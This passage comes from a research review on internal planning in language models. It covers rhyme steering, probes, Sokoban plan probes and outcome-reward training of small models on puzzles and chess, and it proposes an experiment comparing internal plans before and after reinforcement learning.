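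The 63% is a rough estimate because it rests on five prompt pairs with 20 samples each. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and a confidence interval from resampling only five pairs is probably too narrow. The difference between models is much better supported, because Ma and Rui repeated the comparison on more data by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. Steering at the line break worked in 85% to 95% of cases in Gemma-3-27B between layers 30 and 40, and hardly at all in the other two models.

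It is less certain that Gemma-3-27B has chosen a word at the line break. The patch may carry only the sound of "dread", which the model would use later to choose a rhyme. Ma and Rui did not test whether the words before the rhyme prepared for it. Their negative results also don't rule out planning in Qwen and Llama, which may plan somewhere else or choose the rhyme only after starting the line.

### Whether the wording prepares for the rhyme

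Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested that preparation in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average activations for first lines with each of two rhyme sounds, *A* and *B*, and added a multiple of the difference at a single token:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_B - \bar{h}_A)$$

Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma-3-27B result agrees with Ma and Rui. Size alone doesn't explain the transfer, since Gemma-3-12B is larger than Gemma-2-9B but doesn't have it. The line break was also where changing the planned word worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

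To test whether the upcoming rhyme influenced the earlier words in a line, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the rest. For example, the model should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" if that rhyme had influenced the words before it. In all the models, the completions had the original rhyme sound more often than chance. After steering, they had the new sound about as often as they had the original without steering. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

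Hanna and Ameisen had found that steered lines from Qwen-3 models did not make the new rhyme easier to produce. But they kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which could have hidden a modest contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues instead removed the first line, so the model could use only the wording.

But a shared subject could look like preparation in the test by Maar and colleagues. First lines that end in "-ight" may often be about light or darkness, so averaging 85 of them could produce a vector that encodes the subject as well as the sound. A second line about the moon would then tend to end in "night" even without preparation for that word. Comparing first lines on the same subject with different rhymes would help separate the two explanations.

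Much of the preparation may also happen late in the second line. In four couplets from Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the model's choice of continuation. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected the output only near the end of the second line. This is more consistent with the short planned phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found than with a plan for the whole line.

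Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions, for example from "eye" to "heart". In all 23 models, the article changed from "an" to "a" before the noun appeared. The steering vector may partly encode the article itself. Hanna and Ameisen tested this possibility in their own study by holding the intermediate features fixed.

### How far ahead, and how many continuations

A different method avoids training a probe to predict a chosen target. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, argue that a probe's accuracy depends partly on its own capacity and on how complex the target is. They instead trained a network to compress groups of activations into a limited set of codes. They then measured the mutual information between the codes *A* for one part of the computation and the codes *B* for another:

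$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

*A* and *B* share one bit of information if each has two equally common codes and the code for one always determines the code for the other, and they share none if they are independent. Comparing the activations before the output with those at successive output tokens gives a measure of the planning horizon.

That horizon depended on the task. The activations before the output shared information with distant tokens when the task required foresight, but mostly with the next token when local syntax governed the task. Training on multi-token prediction modestly lengthened the horizon. The activations also contained information about correct continuations that the models did not produce, and the amount varied with the task's difficulty and the model's quality.

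This last result could mean that the models consider several options, but path-finding, one of the tasks, allows another explanation. The prompt already contains every route, so activations that record the graph would also share information with the unused routes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Their method averages over many prompts and cannot show whether an unused continuation influenced the model's choice.

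### The two kinds of probe side by side

| | Sokoban plan probes | Probes for future text |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The agent's next move onto each square and the next push of a box off it | Later tokens, a rhyme, a property of the response or the next paragraph |
| Ground truth | The agent's later moves, in levels whose solutions researchers can check | The model's later text, usually with no single correct version |
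| Horizon | At least 50 moves for box pushes | A few tokens to a whole response, with less detail at longer range |
| Baseline | The same probe on the raw board | Guessing, word frequencies, other positions or a few revealed tokens |
| Causal test | Changing the encoded route often changed the agent's route | Under 10% success for story animals; 63% for rhymes at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and almost none in the other large models |
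| Revision over time | Plans became more accurate with extra computation, and the agent replaced bad ones | Accuracy changed during a response, but nobody showed a model correcting a plan |
| Evidence of alternatives | Two routes active at once, with one suppressing the other | Information about unused continuations, with no test of its influence |

The evidence of competing routes in the Sokoban column comes from the network's channels, not from probes.

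Several of the Sokoban safeguards would work for any text. Researchers could train a probe on the prompt alone, or on another model's activations for the same prompt, and count only the improvement over that baseline. They could also keep their probes small and test them on networks with random weights. Causal tests also need controls. Ma and Rui inserted activations from an unrelated sentence, which almost never produced the target rhyme. Random vectors served as a similar control in Sokoban.

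Studying revision is harder without a known correct plan. Dong and colleagues found that probe accuracy was high at the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They suggest that the model first forms an overview, then writes more locally, and finally returns to a clearer plan. But they used the same probes throughout, so accuracy may have fallen only because the probes decoded the middle activations less well. In Sokoban, researchers can check whether a revised route avoids a trap, but even if a language model changed the animal it planned to use in a story, there would be no correct animal to judge the change against.

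In Sokoban, researchers can also switch the encoded plan between two valid routes, as Bush and colleagues did. Some language tasks allow part of this test. Maar and colleagues included neutral questions that either of two nouns could answer, so steering could change the answer without making it wrong. These questions specify the last word and its article, but they don't supply a sequence of intermediate steps for a probe to find.

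## Small language models trained with outcome rewards, and the missing bridging experiment

The Sokoban agent learned to plan from rewards, whereas the language models in the last two sections learned mostly by predicting text. Developers now also train language models with outcome reinforcement, which rewards only the final result. If rewards led a small network to plan in its activations, they might do the same in a language model. So far, experiments on small language models have mostly measured search that the models write out, rather than search in their activations.

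### Learning from groups of attempts

A program can check the answer to a puzzle or a maths problem automatically, so researchers also call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many of them use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, describe in detail. The model makes *G* attempts at the same problem, and attempt *i* earns a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

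$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage *A<sub>i</sub>* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of 16 attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. The same advantage applies to every part of an attempt, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt also becomes more likely.

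If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | Groups of 16 that give no signal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 85.1% |
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 85.1% |

Larger groups help only if the success rate isn't too low. At a success rate of 1%, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, but at one in a million it takes about 693,000. When problems vary in difficulty, more groups give no signal than the average success rate suggests. If the model solves half of the problems 20% of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 10%, but 51% of groups give no signal.

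The Sokoban agent started from random weights, but it had only four moves to choose from and earned rewards along the way, so it could make some progress by chance. A language model with random weights would have to hit on a correct answer by choosing repeatedly among some 150,000 tokens. Language models therefore depend on pretraining to make correct answers common enough for the rewards to reinforce.

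Partial credit can make up for some of this. Jayadas and colleagues trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a Wikipedia search tool ("search" in their title means looking things up, not comparing plans). They compared rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words with one that gave credit only for exact matches. The exact-match reward did worst in all three repetitions, even when they scored the models on exact matches. The untrained model answered 9.2% of questions exactly right, and the best run raised this to 35.2%. If every question were equally hard for the untrained model, all five attempts would fail in 62% of the training groups, leaving the exact-match reward with no signal from those groups. The exact-match reward's poor results fit this calculation but don't prove that missing signals were the cause.

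### Models that already backtrack

What a model learned in pretraining can matter more than its size. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models solved few problems at first, but after identical training, Qwen solved about 60% and Llama about 30%.

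Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviors in the models' output: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which still rarely backtracked.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples that displayed them before starting reinforcement learning. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen when the examples showed backtracking. Examples that contained the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30% to 35%, so the extra tokens alone didn't help. Further pretraining on mathematical text, filtered to contain more of the habits, also brought Llama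 up to Qwen's level.

These interventions are good evidence that Llama lacked the habits but could benefit from them. They also fit the calculation above, although Gandhi and colleagues used PPO, which learns to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing attempts within a group. Under either algorithm, training cannot reinforce successful attempts if the model never makes any.

All of this search is in written text, and nothing in the experiment shows that the models compare candidates in their activations.

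One observation does suggest that Qwen may have come to do part of the process internally. Early in training, it wrote comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one solution after another until it found the right one, without evaluating them in words. It must still have recognised the right answer when it reached it. That may require only comparing two numbers, which is much simpler than planning a sequence of moves, but it shows that outcome reinforcement can lead a model to stop writing out a step that it still performs.

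### How much backtracking to teach

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of wrong turns in the training examples. They used solver programs to generate solutions that took a wrong branch and returned a set number of times. They fine-tuned models on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The puzzles were Countdown, Sudoku with 30 to 60 empty cells, and Arc 1D, in which the model has to find and apply a transformation to a row of cells. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

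| Puzzle | Model | No wrong turns | 1 | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| | Llama3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| | Llama3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
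| | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| | Llama3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracking. The Countdown result is convincing because all three models did best with one wrong turn. On Arc 1D, all three did best with no wrong turns. A small set of transformation rules is enough to solve that puzzle, so it makes sense that a model gains little from practising search. The Sudoku results are less reliable. The smaller Qwen model scored 28.9% with five wrong turns but zero with either one or ten, which looks more like unstable training than a smooth relationship. The three puzzles also differ in ways other than difficulty.

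Sudoku is also an example of a missing reward signal. Without the worked examples, the reward stayed at 0.1 throughout training. A properly formatted answer earned 0.1 and a correct one another 0.9, so the model had apparently learned only the format. The model learned systematic search from the worked examples. On most of the other puzzles, reinforcement learning alone produced reasoning that went straight from start to finish. On Countdown, the model did backtrack, but often by redoing the whole calculation instead of returning to the step that had gone wrong.

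### Chess, where the models lacked the basics

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used GRPO to train three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on chess puzzles. Each prompt gave the position as a line of text and listed the legal moves, and the model could reason in writing before choosing one. In one version of the training, the model received a reward only for choosing the best move. In the other, the reward depended on the chance of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues. Neither version rewarded the reasoning itself.

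Two of the three models failed to learn when rewarded only for the best move. The graded reward generally worked better, and also beat fine-tuning on the correct moves without reasoning. But every model levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of the puzzles, compared with 66.5% for chess models rated 1,800 Elo. Fine-tuning two of the models beforehand on 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 made their reasoning more thorough but did not raise this plateau.

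Hwang and colleagues blame a lack of chess knowledge. They gave the untrained models a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting position, and none of the models got any right. When asked to choose the better of two moves, the instruction-tuned models were right 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that can't give the position after a few moves can hardly compare lines of play, either in its written reasoning or internally.

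The first test may exaggerate the problem. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, point out that language models struggle to read the compact notation for positions because of how it splits into tokens, so they added a list of the pieces and their squares to each prompt. To supply the missing knowledge, they gave another language model Stockfish's solutions to about 40,000 puzzles and had it explain each one as if it were discovering the answer itself. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on these explanations and then used reinforcement learning on other puzzles.

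The Qwen model's accuracy started near zero and rose to 40.9% after fine-tuning and 48.1% after reinforcement. Most of the improvement came from the explanations used in fine-tuning. The test set differed from that of Hwang and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the low ceiling was clearly not a fixed limit for small language models. On the 100 hardest puzzles, accuracy fell from 26% to 22% during reinforcement. That drop could be chance, but there is no sign that reinforcement helped the model solve harder problems.

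The trained model wrote about 180 tokens per puzzle, compared with more than 6,400 for the model that had written its explanations. It may do part of the calculation in its activations, or it may recognise familiar patterns, as Tang and colleagues suggest. We can't tell which from puzzle scores, for the same reason that we couldn't tell from playing strength how Leela chooses its moves.

### Whether outcome training adds abilities

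Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement mostly makes a model's existing solutions more frequent. They compared models before and after training by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For a problem with success rate *p*,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Yue and colleagues report that, in several model families, trained models solve more problems than the original models when given one attempt per problem, but fewer when given many. For example, suppose the original model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average success rate from 1% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the original model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained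 model solves only the first. Yue and colleagues conclude that the original models already contained all the reasoning paths of the trained ones.

Hwang and colleagues read their chess results as support for this view. Gandhi and colleagues' finding that Llama needed examples of backtracking also fits it. Cai and colleagues, by contrast, say that their method takes models beyond their original abilities. Their Sudoku results support this, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model initially solved none of the puzzles. But their method, like Tang and colleagues' chess training, included worked examples of search. The two positions are compatible if supervised examples teach the model the new procedure and reinforcement makes the model use it more reliably.

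The claim should not be taken further, for two reasons. With enough attempts, pass@k counts lucky guesses as abilities. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, random guessing finds the best one within 256 attempts 99.98% of the time. Reinforcement could also combine behaviors that rarely occur together. If a hard problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 1% of the time, it would solve the problem about once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, which no test of the original model could detect. Training on easier problems that need one step each might raise its accuracy on every step to 90%, and it would then solve the hard problem 35% of the time. This requires a mix of easy and hard problems, which also helped small transformers learn to search graphs.

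The distinction between gaining a new ability and using an existing one more often matters less than it seems for planning in activations. Hanna and Ameisen found that mid-sized Qwen models had the link from "accountant" to "an" but often failed to activate it strongly enough. If reinforcement strengthened such a link, a model that had planned occasionally would plan reliably, even though pass@k might hardly change at large *k*. Researchers have to compare the model's internals before and after training to find out whether this happens.

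### The comparison that is missing

None of the studies described so far compares a model's internal plans before and after outcome reinforcement. Nainani and colleagues found plans in Gemma both with and without instruction tuning, but instruction tuning is a different intervention. Hanna and Ameisen also tested Qwen models with and without instruction tuning, but compared only how often the models chose the right word. They attribute the mixed results to the training data. In their view, choosing "a" or "an" resembles pretraining text, while the task with "is" and "are" involves arithmetic, a focus of instruction tuning.

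Hanna and Ameisen propose that models may face more pressure to plan if they train on their own outputs and poor planning affects their training. Xu and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning in their star-graph study because it usually lets a model write out its reasoning, which makes it hard to ensure that any planning happens in the activations. The missing experiment therefore has to train a model on its own outputs, with consequences for poor planning, while preventing it from writing out its reasoning.

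| Part | Choice | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does training on a model's own outputs strengthen its internal plans? | Suggested by Hanna and Ameisen |
| Models | Base versions of Qwen-3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | Among the models that Hanna and Ameisen tested |
| Puzzle | Small Sokoban levels written as text, solvable in two to eight pushes | New here, following the Sokoban studies |
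| Main training | Outcome rewards, with only the pushes allowed as output | New here, in response to the concern of Xu and colleagues |
| Control | A copy fine-tuned on the same solutions | New here; Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a control on the best moves |
| Measurement | Probes with interventions, at checkpoints before, during and after training | Probes with interventions suggested by Hanna and Ameisen; before-and-after comparison new here |

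### How the experiment would work

Sokoban suits this purpose because some mistakes are permanent, so the right first push can depend on the last one. For levels this small, a simple program can list every shortest solution. Researchers could also reuse the probes from the Sokoban agent and compare the results directly. The base versions of Qwen-3 are preferable to the released chat models, whose further training could have changed how they plan.

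The chess results show that a model has to know the rules first, so all copies would start by learning to predict the board after random legal pushes. This teaches the rules without showing any plans. The researchers would then select training levels that the model solves between 10% and 90% of the time, so that fewer than a fifth of groups of 16 would lack a signal.

Four copies of this starting model would then be trained in different ways. The first receives a reward only if its list of pushes solves the level, and it may write nothing else. The second is fine-tuned on every correct solution the first produces, in the same order, so both see the same successes but only the first learns from its own failures. The third trains like the first, but with the rewards shuffled among the attempts in each group, to show which changes come from further training of any kind. The fourth may reason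 in writing before it answers, as frontier models do.

The main measurement comes just before the model writes its first push, because a written push becomes part of the model's input, where a probe could read it. For the copy that is allowed to reason, the measurement has to come before the reasoning starts. At each square, a probe would predict the direction in which the model will next push a box off that square, subject to the safeguards already described.

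Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's solutions more uniform, and uniform solutions are easier to predict from the board alone. A probe could therefore become more accurate even if the model's planning stayed the same. To control for this, the researchers should train new probes and new board-only baselines at every checkpoint, and compare checkpoints on levels where both models write the same solution. They should also apply the first checkpoint's probe to the later ones. If it still works, the model probably still encodes its plan in the same format.

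The intervention would use levels with two equally short solutions that begin with different pushes. The researchers would alter the activations to encode the solution that the model was not going to use. The intervention succeeds if the model then writes that solution from beginning to end. Subtracting the success rate of random vectors of the same size gives the effect of the encoded plan, *E*. Since both copies start from the same checkpoint, the contribution of reinforcement is

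$$E_{\text{reinforced}} - E_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

If the effect starts at 10% and rises to 40% in the reinforced copy and 35% in the fine-tuned copy, training on good solutions accounts for 25 points of the 30-point increase and reinforcement for the other five.

A second intervention would test for what Hanna and Ameisen call backward planning. The researchers would change only the model's encoding of the last push, so that the box reaches its target from the left instead of from below. If the model plans backward, its earlier pushes should change to bring the box to the left side of the target.

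Neither intervention can show that the model searches. To test for search, the researchers could use pairs of levels in which a single wall, far from the box, blocks the shorter of two routes. A model that searches might represent both routes in its middle layers, and the blocked one might fade in later layers. The researchers would then have to restore the blocked route by reversing the wall's influence on it, as Taufeeque and colleagues did when they made their agent plan a path through a wall.

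Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which give a more detailed picture than probes and already exist for Qwen-3 models. But a transcoder approximates a particular set of weights and may fit worse after those weights change. Hanna and Ameisen say probes are less flexible because each task needs new ones, though that matters little with a single puzzle.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | Accuracy without written reasoning | Effect of the encoded plan | Compared with the fine-tuned copy |
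|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from its own mistakes makes the model plan | Rises | Rises, including for later pushes | Clearly larger |
| Practice on good solutions is enough | Rises | Rises | About the same |
| Training teaches better heuristics | Rises, but less where a distant wall matters | Stays near zero | About the same |
| Search moves into the writing | Rises little in the copy that may reason | Stays near its starting level in that copy | Does not apply |

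More than one of these could be true. For example, a model might learn to plan the last two pushes and use heuristics for the rest. Testing the starting checkpoint would help answer a version of the question Yue and colleagues raised. If the encoded plan already has some effect in that checkpoint and the original probe keeps working, reinforcement has probably strengthened an existing mechanism. If the effect appears only during training, a new mechanism is more likely, although the plan may have been present earlier in a form the probe could not detect.

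The copy allowed to reason in writing is the closest to a frontier model. Studying it would show directly whether rewarding written plans strengthens or weakens planning in activations. *What Can't Jev Decide?* offers only indirect evidence on this question.

### Cost

A university group could afford the experiment. Jayadas and colleagues paid about $120 to $140 for each full training run of their 0.8-billion-parameter model. Four conditions with three repetitions each make twelve runs, or roughly $1,600. If cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters, twelve runs would cost about $8,000 for a 4-billion-parameter model and $27,000 for a 14-billion-parameter one. These estimates are probably too high, because a list of pushes is much shorter than a series of Wikipedia searches, and fine-tuning is cheaper than reinforcement learning.

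The hardware is also ordinary. Tang and colleagues trained their chess model on four H100 processors, and *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a long series of such experiments that used only one or a few processors. Hanna and Ameisen's analysis took about one day on a single large processor. Developing the probes and interventions would probably take more of the researchers' time than the training.

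### What a null result would mean

The experiment might find that reinforcement doesn't increase the effect of the encoded plan. If accuracy also didn't rise, the model didn't learn the puzzle, and the result wouldn't be evidence about the pressure to plan. The share of groups without a signal would show whether the levels were too hard.

If accuracy rose without any written reasoning but the encoded plan still had no effect, the model may have learned heuristics, or it may have stored its plans in a form that the probes missed. To tell which, the researchers need a model of the same kind that is known to plan. They could train another copy to write out the whole plan first and then remove the written steps one by one, as Xu and colleagues did with their tiny transformer. If this copy still solved levels that heuristics cannot, and the probes and interventions worked on it but not on the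 copy trained with outcome rewards, heuristics would be the better explanation. If the probes and interventions failed on both copies, the problem would be with those methods.

The reinforced and fine-tuned copies might also improve equally. That would count against Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion, at least for this puzzle, but not against planning in language models. It would mean that improvement depends on good solutions, whether the model finds them itself or imitates them.

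With 400 test levels per copy and success rates of about 35%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two copies would extend about seven percentage points in either direction, before allowing for variation between training runs. That variation may be larger than the sampling error, since Saparov and colleagues found that some of their small transformers learned to search and others did not, depending on their random starting weights. Three repetitions would reveal a large effect of reinforcement learning but could easily miss a modest one.
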